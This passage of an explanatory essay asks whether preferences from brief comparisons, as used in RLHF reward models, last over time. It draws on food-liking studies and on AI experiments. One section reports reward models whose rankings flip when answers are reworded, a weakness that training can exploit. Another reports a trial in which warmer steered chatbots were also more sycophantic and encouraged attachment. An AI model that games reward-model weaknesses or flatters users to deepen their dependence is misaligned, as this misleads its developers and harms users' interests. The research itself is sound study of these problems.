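So the blind choice was a poor guide to what people went on to buy. A product that won 73% of blind choices made up only about a tenth of participants' purchases a few months later. Price doesn't explain this, because the national brands cost 20% to 37% more. The figures aren't directly comparable, since shoppers choose among many products and the tasting offered two. Participants also volunteered for the tasting, so they may have differed from other shoppers in ways the comparison didn't account for.

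Bronnenberg and colleagues think that people gradually forgot what they had learned from the tasting. If so, the blind preference was real but had little influence in a shop full of familiar packaging. But purchases don't show how much people enjoyed the food at home, and someone can keep buying one brand out of habit while liking another more.

### Changing what annotators see and are asked

The design of the screen annotators work on can affect their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game. Players usually lose one point per move, gain one for a coin, gain 50 for reaching the destination and lose 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught all participants these rules, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

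People can judge such paths by at least two standards. Suppose one path picks up a coin but heads away from the destination, for a total of −2 points, while another heads straight for the destination and scores −3. The first has the higher "partial return", the researchers' term for the points collected so far. The second shows better decisions because it is closer to earning the 50 points. It therefore has lower "regret", which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play. Either measure can supply the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better. Most RLHF methods assume that people judge by partial return.

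The three experiments were meant to move people towards one standard or the other. The first showed each path's points or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. The second taught people to calculate one of the two and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. A neutral group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up to the second experiment trained people on the driving game and then tested them on a spaceship game.

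| What the researchers changed | People per group | Significant shift towards points collected? | Significant shift towards better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People without this training also already judged largely by the quality of the decisions, which left less room for a shift. In another follow-up, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly changed people's answers, but towards a different standard from the one the researchers intended.

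The first experiment is the most convincing because it had the most participants. The significance tests for the others compared hundreds of individual judgments from only nine or ten people per group, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention. The trained groups also saw a different question, so their results combine the effects of training and wording.

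One objection to this approach is that it steers annotators towards the designer's model. If the formula doesn't describe how people judge, the developer could look for a better formula instead of training people to fit this one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people turn their underlying values into answers, not the values themselves. They add that even a perfect formula might be hard to use in training, so developers may have good reason to want answers that fit a simpler one.

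This reply works well for the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the same point values and could check whether a system trained on the answers played well by them. In most of the experiments, it did so more often than a system trained on the neutral group's answers. But if annotators are judging which of two condolence messages is kinder, nobody knows what values they held beforehand. A new wording might reveal those values or replace them, and nobody could tell which from the answers alone.

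The two standards can also both be right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a bad decision. They suggest that developers could collect answers to both questions. For a single chatbot answer, the standards mostly lead to the same choice, but they can differ when annotators judge part of a long task. For example, one AI agent may have finished two easy files while another has finished none but found the cause of the bug. An annotator asked only "Which is better?" doesn't know whether to reward finished work or good judgment.

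Annotators' answers may also depend on what they think the task is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them, and sometimes answered against their own judgment to teach it a norm.

### When the reward model reacts to wording

Wording might affect a reward model's preferences even if it didn't affect those of the annotators whose choices trained it. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026), researchers looked for cases where rewording two answers without changing their meaning reversed a reward model's preference. They started with pairs of answers that the model ranked correctly and found the words that most affected each answer's score. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replace those words with similar ones, and repeated this until the ranking flipped.

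In one pair, both answers replied to someone who said they felt much better when drunk. The better answer suggested deep breathing or mindfulness instead of alcohol, and the worse one expressed happiness that the person was enjoying drinking. The reworded answers made the same points, but the reward model now scored the worse one higher.

The paper reports such flips even in two Skywork models that were among the best on a standard benchmark. The researchers searched for flips and analysed only the pairs where they had found one, so the results don't show how common flips are. But even rare flips could matter, because training a language model against a reward model is also a search for text that scores highly.

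In another test, the researchers added a sentence to the better answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe. This also flipped rankings, but that is less clearly a fault, because a warning is information that a person might reasonably take seriously.

The paper counts a flip as instability only if people would keep their original preference. To check this, a developer has to show both versions to people as well as to the reward model. If people's preferences also flip, as some annotators' seemed to with reworded requests in PluriHarms, the model may have learned its sensitivity to wording or context from them. Correcting only the model would then make it worse at predicting people's answers, though perhaps a better guide to what they value.

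The researchers also tried to repair the models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and trained a small correction to the score based on those features. For the larger Skywork model, tested on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the correction restored the right ranking in 81% of pairs with added sentences but only 21% of reworded pairs. An added sentence is easy to spot, whereas the effect of rewording is spread over many small changes.

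### When an AI system should react to the situation

A system that ignored every change in its input would be stable but not very useful, because some changes affect what people want. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants can tell when a user's stated preference applies. The benchmark contains 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation.

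In one example, someone at a market stall wants advice on which coffee to buy and says they prefer to drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. In the first situation, they have enough credit for that coffee. In the second, they can afford only coffee from a self-serve urn.

Eight models took the test in two forms. In the first, they chose from four replies and had to get both situations in a pair right. They succeeded on 24% to 66% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for random choices. In the second, they wrote their own answers. Of the pairs that the researchers kept, both answers were appropriate in only 4% to 18%, and the models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest when choosing replies (66%) but only 9% when writing its own.

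In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply both times. When it wrote its own reply for the user with little credit, it advised them to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. This counts as a failure on the benchmark. But someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice, so the low scores may partly reflect the benchmark's strict standard for when to drop a preference.

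Other features of the test make the low scores hard to interpret. One AI model wrote the situations and another judged the answers. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another with company, which a person might find helpful. Still, the models did better at choosing an answer than at writing one, which suggests that they can often identify when a preference doesn't apply but fail to act on it. A stricter instruction helped only partly, raising GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing from 18% to 27%.

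### Giving context to a reward model

PairPref tests assistants, but a reward model can also take the situation into account. It already reads the prompt, so a developer can add a description of the context, c, such as the season or the user's purpose. The training method stays the same, and the formula becomes:

P(A over B in context c) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A, c) − r(B, c))))

Suppose 80% of people choose soup over salad in winter and 20% do in summer. A reward model that is given the season can learn a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of soup in winter and the same gap in favour of salad in summer. Without the season, and with equal numbers of answers from each, it learns a gap of zero, which is wrong in both seasons. If 90% of the answers came from winter, soup would get 74% of the choices, and the model without the season would learn a gap of 1.05 in favour of soup and recommend it even in summer.

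Context helps only if someone records it both when the annotator chooses and when the system is in use. In PairPref, Lu and colleagues compared how often five models chose the preference-based reply in two situations. Removing the situation from the input reduced the difference from more than 50 percentage points to about zero for all five models, because the two inputs were then identical. Neither more training nor a larger model would make the situations distinguishable without that information.

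The data also have to include more than one context. If every annotator answers in winter, labeling the answers "winter" provides no direct evidence about preferences in summer. Developers could ask annotators to imagine a hot day, but people don't always predict their own preferences well. At the supermarket tastings, the share who preferred the store's version was 29 percentage points higher than the share who had predicted, only moments earlier, that they would.

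Paired choices also can't reveal a context that affects both options equally. If a pleasant room raises everyone's enjoyment of soup and salad by the same amount, the increase cancels out when the formula subtracts one score from the other. Ratings could detect the increase, but it wouldn't affect which dish to serve.

Recording irrelevant influences is also useful because it lets a developer remove their effects. For example, if the developer randomises which output appears on the left and records the positions, the model can estimate the advantage of being on the left separately, and the developer can leave it out when scoring outputs for users. The effect of season should stay in the score because it still matters when someone is deciding what to eat.

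## How liking changes with repeated exposure

Developers rarely record how often a person has already encountered what they are judging. Premise 5, that a preference survives continued use, implies that earlier exposure makes no difference. Researchers have tested this by repeatedly giving people the same food or smell and asking each time how much they like it. Liking often changes, but it can rise in one person and fall in another, and people are poor at predicting whether their own will rise or fall.

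### Four kinds of change

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking caused by repeated encounters with something. Psychologist Robert Zajonc described it in 1968, mostly using things people had no prior opinion about. The effect builds over separate encounters, often days apart. In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, for example, adults' average liking for fava beans rose from 5.09 to 6.41 after repeated exposure. Liking didn't change in two other groups, where the researchers paired the beans with another flavour or with nutrients. Those groups had presumably met the beans about as often, so exposure doesn't guarantee the effect.

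Satiation, by contrast, is a fall in liking caused by recent consumption, and it wears off after a break. According to Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, it depends on how much someone has consumed, how varied it was and how long ago they last had any. In *Television and eating*, people's liking for their favourite snack dropped by 8% or 9% in a single session.

Some of a drop like that may come from fullness, which makes all food less appealing. Sensory-specific satiety is the fall in liking for the food just eaten relative to other foods. Suppose someone's rating for cheese drops from 80 to 60 after a plate of it, while their rating for an apple they have only tasted drops from 75 to 70. The sensory-specific part is 20 − 5 = 15 points. This effect is why people who don't want any more pasta still want dessert. It starts within minutes and mostly fades within hours.

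Boredom develops more slowly, over days or weeks, so people can be hungry and still bored with their usual breakfast. Liem and Zandstra (2009), in *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, define it as a lowered acceptance of a food that depends on how many times someone has eaten it. It is hard to tell whether boredom goes away, because the longer studies described below tested people only while they kept eating the food. If liking returns after a month without the food, boredom is a slow form of satiation; otherwise, the person's preference has drifted and the old rating is out of date.

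### Five patterns in drinks and snacks

Liking can change in different ways in different people at the same time, which makes averages hard to interpret. Monteleone writes in *You should read this 2* that the sensory scientist E. P. Köster listed five common fallacies of food research in 2003. The first two were the assumptions that people are uniform and that they are consistent.

Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food*, looked for such differences among 45 male students in the Netherlands. For six days in a row, 23 students tried eight supermarket drinks every morning, and the other 22 tried six milk-based nutritional drinks every afternoon. They drank as much of each as they wanted, up to 100 millilitres, and rated its pleasantness from 1 to 7. They had to fast for two hours beforehand, so satiation from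 an earlier meal should have had little effect.

This produced 316 records, one for each man and drink. An algorithm then grouped records whose ratings were similar to one another from day to day. When it formed five groups, ratings stayed level in two, fell in two and rose in one.

| Pattern | Estimated starting level | Change per day | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike, stable | 1.5 | None | 26 |
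| Dislike, rising | 2.8 | +0.34 | 36 |
| Slight dislike, falling | 3.6 | −0.12 | 60 |
| Liking, falling | 5.2 | −0.11 | 90 |
| Strong liking, stable | 5.9 | None | 104 |

These changes nearly cancel out. When each pattern is weighted by its number of records, liking falls by an average of less than 0.1 points over the six days. That average alone would suggest that liking was stable, although 59% of the records belong to patterns in which it rose or fell.

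The researchers repeated the analysis on older data from 53 people who had eaten four snacks on each of five days and rated them on a ten-centimetre line. This time three patterns were stable. In one, ratings started at 2.6 and rose by about 0.25 a day. In another, they started at 6.6 and fell by about 0.6 a day, moving from liking to dislike.

The average rating for one of the snacks, a wholemeal biscuit with chocolate, started near neutral and then rose, but few individual eaters went from neutral to moderate liking. Each of the four lower patterns contained between 20% and 25% of the eaters, and the remaining 11% liked the biscuit very much throughout. Those in the rising pattern began by disliking the biscuit and ended up disliking it slightly less. Averages can also hide divided opinions. For a yogurt drink with orange and cinnamon, 41% of the men's records were in the two highest patterns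 in the table, while 50% were in the stable-dislike pattern or the one that began at 3.6 and fell.

Dalenberg and colleagues chose five groups partly by judgment. Statistical methods for choosing the number of groups suggested four to six for the drinks and two to six for the snacks. The researchers settled on five because none of the changes they expected appeared with fewer groups, and a sixth group looked like noise. The men had tasted every drink three times in a brain scanner the day before the ratings began, so the ratings did not capture their first impressions of the drinks.

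The changes were also small compared with differences in how much people liked a drink overall. Those differences accounted for 76% of the variation between records, while rises and falls over the six days accounted for 7%.

### Likers, dislikers and regression to the mean

Researchers can repeat smells much faster than foods. Ferdenzi, Poncelet and colleagues (2014), in *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing*, had 26 students in Lyon smell anise and chocolate 20 times each within about an hour and rate the pleasantness from 0 to 100 each time. They chose these two smells because people disagree about how pleasant they are. They used each student's first rating of a smell to class the student as a liker or disliker of it.

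The likers' ratings fell by an average of 0.69 points per sniff, or about 13 points in total. The dislikers' ratings rose by 0.16 points per sniff, which wasn't statistically significant. By the twentieth sniff, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Ferdenzi and colleagues call this affective habituation, a fading of the emotional response towards neutral. For anise, the overall average would have hidden this effect, because the mean trend across all 26 people was zero even though individual trends ranged from a fall of 2.2 points per sniff to a rise of 3.6.

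Some of this convergence would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Someone who gives a smell a very high first rating probably likes it, but luck has probably pushed the rating up as well, perhaps through a good mood or a careless click. The same luck is unlikely to strike twice, so the next rating will tend to be closer to average. This is regression to the mean. If M is the average rating, r is the correlation between ratings on two occasions, and the ratings are equally spread out both times, then:

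expected later rating = M + r × (first rating − M)

Suppose M is 50 and r is 0.7, which is close to the correlations found when adults retasted sweet drinks. Suppose also that researchers sort people by their first rating and nobody's liking changes.

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Third rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likers | 80 | 71 | 71 |
| Dislikers | 20 | 29 | 29 |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 points to 42 between the first rating and the second, then stays there. A real change would usually continue between the second rating and the third. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the problem by using the first rating only to sort people into groups and measuring change from the second rating onwards.

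Ferdenzi and colleagues included the first rating when they measured change, but they fitted a straight line through all 20 ratings, so an error in the first one has only a small effect on the slope. If luck had made the likers' first ratings 10 points too high and their other ratings were level, the line would fall by only 0.14 points per sniff. The first ratings would have to be 48 points too high to produce the observed fall of 0.69. So the likers probably did tire of the smells, unless whatever raised their first rating also raised the next several. The dislikers' smaller rise would appear if their first ratings were only 11 points too low, so regression to the mean could explain all of it. It could also explain part of why the groups differed at the first sniff and not at the last.

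The likers also took shorter and smaller sniffs as the hour went on. This is useful evidence because the researchers hadn't used sniffing to form the groups. But the likers also rated the smells as weaker over time, so their noses may have become less sensitive. Ferdenzi and colleagues doubt this, because a loss of sensitivity should have made the smells seem weaker to everyone, and the dislikers' intensity ratings tended to rise.

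Dalenberg and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid regression to the mean, because the algorithm sorts records by the ratings from every day, not just the first. But if some men's ratings drift upwards by chance, the algorithm can group them together, and a significance test on the same ratings will then show a rise. Running the analysis on simulated people with fixed tastes and realistic noise would show how much of a rise to expect from chance.

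In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), forty people smelled six odours and an odourless pen once in each of six sessions, which were at least a day apart. They rated pleasantness from 0 to 600. Average ratings rose for lilac, a shampoo fragrance and the odourless pen, and possibly for leather. Ratings did not change significantly for strawberry, the best-liked smell at the start, or for the smells of cheese and faeces.

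Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because it would have raised the ratings of the worst smells and lowered the rating of the best one. The top of the scale may have limited how far strawberry's rating could rise. The researchers think there was enough room, since the average rating was about 95 points below the maximum, but some people must have had less. The largest rise, 111 points, was for the odorless pen, and it is hard to describe that as people coming to like a smell. They may have become more comfortable with the task, or learned to welcome a break from the cheese smell.

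The two odour studies suggest that the time between exposures affects liking. People came to like pleasant smells less when they sniffed them about once a minute, and mildly pleasant smells more when the sniffs were days apart. But the studies also used different smells and people, so a proper test would give the same smells on both schedules.

### Weeks of meals at home

People use most products for much longer than six days. *Are meat substitutes liked better over time?* (Hoek, Elzerman and colleagues, 2013) followed 89 people in the Netherlands who cooked with the same product at home twice a week for ten weeks. The researchers assigned each person tofu, chicken or Quorn (a meat substitute made from a fungus). They didn't tell participants what the product was or that it would be the same each time. Participants could choose the rest of the meal, and they rated the product from 0 to 100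 after eating.

| Product | Average liking, first meal | Average liking, twentieth meal | People whose liking rose | People whose liking fell | No trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 81 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Tofu | 68 | 60 | 17 | 13 | 1 |
| Quorn | 60 | 54 | 11 | 16 | 3 |

Average liking fell for all three products. The study provides good evidence that most people got bored with the chicken, but little evidence that people grow fond of tofu. Hoek and colleagues emphasise that more than half of the tofu eaters came to like it more, and they attribute this to mere exposure. But they counted a trend as a rise if it was at least 0.1 points per meal, which adds up to only about 2 points out of 100 over the whole study. With a threshold that low, random variation alone would put most people in either the rising or the falling group, in roughly equal numbers. Tofu's split of 17 rising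 to 13 falling is compatible with that, but chicken's split of 5 to 19 is not.

Liking for the whole meal didn't fall with any of the products. People whose liking for the product fell more also cooked a wider range of meals and switched between them more often. Hoek and colleagues think these people were trying to relieve their boredom. If so, a home test measures how well people can keep a product enjoyable by changing what they have with it, which a laboratory test usually can't measure.

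Liem and Zandstra studied snacking at home among 242 children in Istanbul. Most of the children received the same snack every day for three weeks, some could choose between three, and a control group received none between the tests. By the end, the children who had been eating the snacks gave lower ratings for how much they wanted to eat them right then. But among children without a choice, the researchers report a significant fall in liking only for a large chocolate and hazelnut bar, not for small pieces with the same flavour. They therefore recommend small snacks.

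Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Each child received a snack that he or she had ranked first or second at the start. The large bar was the least popular snack overall, so the children who received it liked it unusually well, and their ratings had the most room to drop back. For the small pieces, the paper reports a t-value of 2.49 with 40 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.10, but that t-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. If the t-value is right, liking for the small pieces also changed significantly.

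### Can people forecast the change?

If people knew how their liking would change, a food company could ask them. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, tested whether people can predict this. Participants predicted how much they would come to like a food and some short pieces of music, then ate the food and listened to the music every day for about a week. The food was ice cream in a pilot study and plain yogurt in the main one.

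People most often predicted that their liking would fall, even in cases where it rose or their dislike eased. *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (Loewenstein and Schkade, 1997) explains that the ice cream eaters were right to expect a fall and the yogurt eaters were wrong. The changes individuals predicted also had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced, so those who expected to tire of the yogurt most were hardly more likely to do so than anyone else.

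Kahneman and Snell report substantial stability in people's tastes, whereas Loewenstein and Schkade write that feelings changed substantially. Both can be accurate, because the people who liked yogurt most on the first day could mostly still be the ones who liked it most on the last, even if everyone's ratings had changed, some more than others. Dalenberg and colleagues found something similar with drinks, with large, lasting differences in liking alongside smaller changes.

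Small changes are also hard to measure, which makes any forecast look worse. A measured change is the difference between two ratings, and luck affects both. Suppose that a share R of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between people and the rest is luck, and that the first and last ratings have a correlation of c. If the ratings are equally spread out on both days, the share of the variation in measured changes that is real is:

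(R − c)/(1 − c)

If R is 0.8 and c is 0.7, this is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Even if people predicted their true change perfectly, the correlation between their predictions and the measured change would then be only √0.33, or about 0.58. This much noise would weaken the correlation considerably but wouldn't bring it close to zero.

The result has also held up with other products. *Paul Rozin: Time management* (Rozin, 2009) describes a study by Rozin and Karlene Hanko in which people used two new foods and two new body products for a week and were very poor at predicting how their liking would change. The students' parents did no better than their children, although Rozin had expected them to because they had 25 more years of experience of themselves. Personality questionnaires may not help predict these changes either. In Hoek and colleagues' study, neither wariness of new foods nor a taste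 for variety predicted whose liking would rise.

Expecting to get bored can lead people to choose too much variety. Loewenstein and Schkade describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson in which students chose snacks for three successive classes. Students who chose all three snacks on the first day picked more variety than those who chose each snack on the day of the class. In follow-up experiments, people who had chosen in advance regretted switching snacks. *Is variety the spice of life* gives the example of a shopper who likes strawberry yogurt best but also buys some vanilla for the week, and ends the week with vanilla left over.

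People can also make the opposite mistake and expect too little change. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack for delivery a week later. The study varied whether the choice and the delivery each took place after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

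| When choosing | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 44% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% |

People did allow for their future hunger, which raised the share of unhealthy choices by 30 to 34 percentage points. But their hunger while choosing also raised the share by about 20 points, although it had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this error projection bias, a tendency to exaggerate how much future tastes will resemble current ones. Projection bias can't fully explain people's forecasts, because the yogurt eaters expected a change in the wrong direction. People may rely on a rule of thumb, such as "I get tired of things", when they think about repetition, and on their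 current feelings when they think about hunger.

When Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The researchers suggest that people were willing to demand self-control of themselves later but not now. They don't think people failed to predict their desires, because the switch happened even when people were equally hungry both times and could have consulted their current desires. An advance choice may therefore reflect what people think they should eat as well as what they expect to enjoy.

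### What a single tasting can predict

A first tasting is most informative about products that someone loves or hates. In both of Dalenberg and colleagues' datasets, the patterns at both ends of the scale were stable. First ratings can also predict how a group will later rank products. On average, Hoek and colleagues' participants liked chicken most, tofu next and Quorn least at both the first meal and the twentieth. By the twentieth, however, the gap between chicken and Quorn had shrunk from 21 points to 14, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

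For products in the middle of the scale, first ratings may not reliably predict even which product people will like more later. Among the drinks, the pattern that began at 3.6 fell to about 3 by the sixth day, while the one that began at 2.8 rose to about 4.5. Unless these two patterns arose by chance, a tester who chose between them on the first day would have picked the one rated lower by the sixth.

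Lévy and Köster (1999), in *The relevance of initial hedonic judgements*, questioned the food industry's use of initial liking ratings to decide which products to launch. In one experiment, people rated three soft drinks in laboratory sessions and then chose between them. Between sessions, different groups drank one of the drinks at home. Lévy and Köster concluded that one rating is often a poor indicator of future liking, but that three days of exposure are enough to reveal a marked change in people's final choice. Dalenberg and colleagues recommend at least four days, because some patterns in their data still changed noticeably between the third day and the fourth.

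Liem and Zandstra's results seem to support this. Among the 37 children with complete records who could choose between three snacks each day, liking at the start didn't significantly predict how often they chose a snack, but liking at the end did. Three features of the study may have made first ratings look less predictive than they are. Both ratings were in the same statistical model, which could have attributed their shared predictive power to the later one. The children had also made all their choices before giving the later rating, and may have come to like what they ate most often. Finally, all three snacks started with average ratings of about 4 out of 5, so there were few differences in initial liking from which to predict choices.

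Repeating a paired preference test after a few weeks would show whether people still preferred the same product, but it could miss a fall in liking for both. A company that had tested chicken against Quorn at the end of Hoek and colleagues' study might well have found that people still preferred chicken, but it wouldn't have learned that they liked it much less than they had ten weeks earlier. A reward model trained on pairwise choices would also miss the change if people tired of both outputs equally.

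## Liking and wanting over weeks of AI use

People who tire of eating chicken twice a week may also tire of an AI system they talk to every day. Premise 5 requires that a preference recorded in a brief comparison last through daily use. Asking people how much they still enjoy the AI is not enough to test this, because people may keep using something they no longer enjoy. Psychologists therefore distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again.

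### Why liking and wanting can separate

The distinction between liking and wanting comes from brain research. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review, describes experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, while blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither reliably changes the signs of pleasure that rats show when they taste the food. These results suggest that dopamine does not produce pleasure, contrary to what scientists had long thought.

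People usually want things roughly in proportion to how much they like them. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the best-known exception, because the drive to take a drug can stay extremely strong long after the drug stops giving pleasure.

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this drive from ordinary conscious desire, and argues that people can't always report it. In one experiment, thirsty people who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who saw neutral faces. They would also pay more for it, although their mood ratings hadn't changed. If wanting can change without people noticing, a questionnaire may miss the change.

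### One model at five levels of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both liking and signs of wanting over four weeks of conversations with AI. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings researchers can access, and varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things and gradually discloses more about itself, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

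A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues added another list, called a steering vector, at one of the middle layers. They adjusted the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm and one cool, until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cool ones more probable. In the trial, they set the dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

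Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the warmth scores of models following written instructions changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The scores of steered models changed by less than 0.25 points, though the steering was stronger than any used in the trial. The unsteered model's warmth also changed easily on request, so the main comparisons are between the two warmer versions and the two cooler ones.

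In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model warmer as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. The model's score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also rose, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. So people with the warmer versions probably received more agreement as well as more friendliness, and the trial can't separate their effects.

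The trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and each person used the same version throughout. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was.

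A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. Differences between these groups are therefore weaker evidence than differences between versions.

### How the ratings changed

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 over the month, while ratings of the cooler versions rose by 0.19 a session, or about 3.6. The rise therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that people got used to the warmth, but the rise in the cooler versions' ratings looks more like the mere exposure effect.

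Regression to the mean can't explain the narrowing, because participants were randomly assigned to groups before anyone had rated anything. Dropout probably doesn't explain it either, since 91% of those who started reached the final session and dropout was similar for all versions.

The narrowing is more certain than either trend on its own. If people became more comfortable with the task, their ratings of every version would have risen a little. The warmer versions would then have lost more appeal than measured and the cooler ones would have gained less, but the difference between them would be unaffected.

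People may also have changed how they used the scale. After three weeks with a curt assistant, someone might rate a conversation as engaging because it was engaging by that assistant's standards. The ratings would then converge more than people's enjoyment did. Kirk and colleagues could have checked this by letting people try another version at the end.

Helpfulness ratings of the warmer and cooler versions differed by 0.2 points on average, and this difference didn't change significantly over the month. The researchers conclude that people tired of the AI's charm while their view of its usefulness stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the warmer versions had almost no lead in helpfulness to lose. Helpfulness ratings also changed in at least one comparison, falling by 0.28 points a session for people discussing emotional matters relative to people discussing policy.

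People most liked the version with a warmth dose of 0.5, and rated the warmest version lower. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are uncomfortable when a machine displays too much emotion or claims a human past. They also had an AI judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, not far below the most popular dose.

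### What first-session ratings get wrong

A developer would have preferred the warmer versions whether relying on ratings from the first session or the twentieth, but on average the preference shrank by more than half. In this trial, Premise 5 therefore holds for the ranking, at least for a month, but not for the size of the preference.

The size of the preference for warmth matters whenever warmth competes with something else. Suppose a cool answer includes careful reasoning that is worth 7 points to users in every session, and a warm answer lacks it. In the first session, warmth is worth 11 points, so users prefer the warm answer by 4. By the twentieth, warmth is worth only 4 points, so they prefer the cool answer by 3. A reward model trained on first impressions would still score the warm answer higher in the twentieth session, even though it correctly predicts that people prefer warmth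 when all else is equal.

If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. But the researchers fitted straight lines to the ratings, which can't show whether the change was slowing down. Most of the drop in appeal could have happened in the first week, as the novelty wore off.

### Signs of wanting

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, on a scale of 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It was 6 points higher with the warmer versions of the AI. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster with the warmer versions.

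By the end of the month, people who had used the warmer versions also expressed a 5.8-point stronger wish to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session group, warmth made no significant difference to this wish a month later.

The rise in separation distress is hard to interpret because it came mainly in the final week. The question was the same every Friday, but by the last Friday the conversations were over for good, so someone whose attachment hadn't changed could reasonably have felt sadder. This problem affects the rise over time much more than the difference between versions.

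Some people may also have been sad to lose a pleasant, paid routine. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A similar comparison group in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have helped show how much of the sadness was about the AI.

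To test behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as in the single-session group, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. People who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9), so the Friday question probably measures something that affects behaviour.

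The goodbyes are less informative about warmth. They were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, and the average difference between warmer and cooler versions wasn't significant. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

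Kirk and colleagues then looked at whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals. They estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

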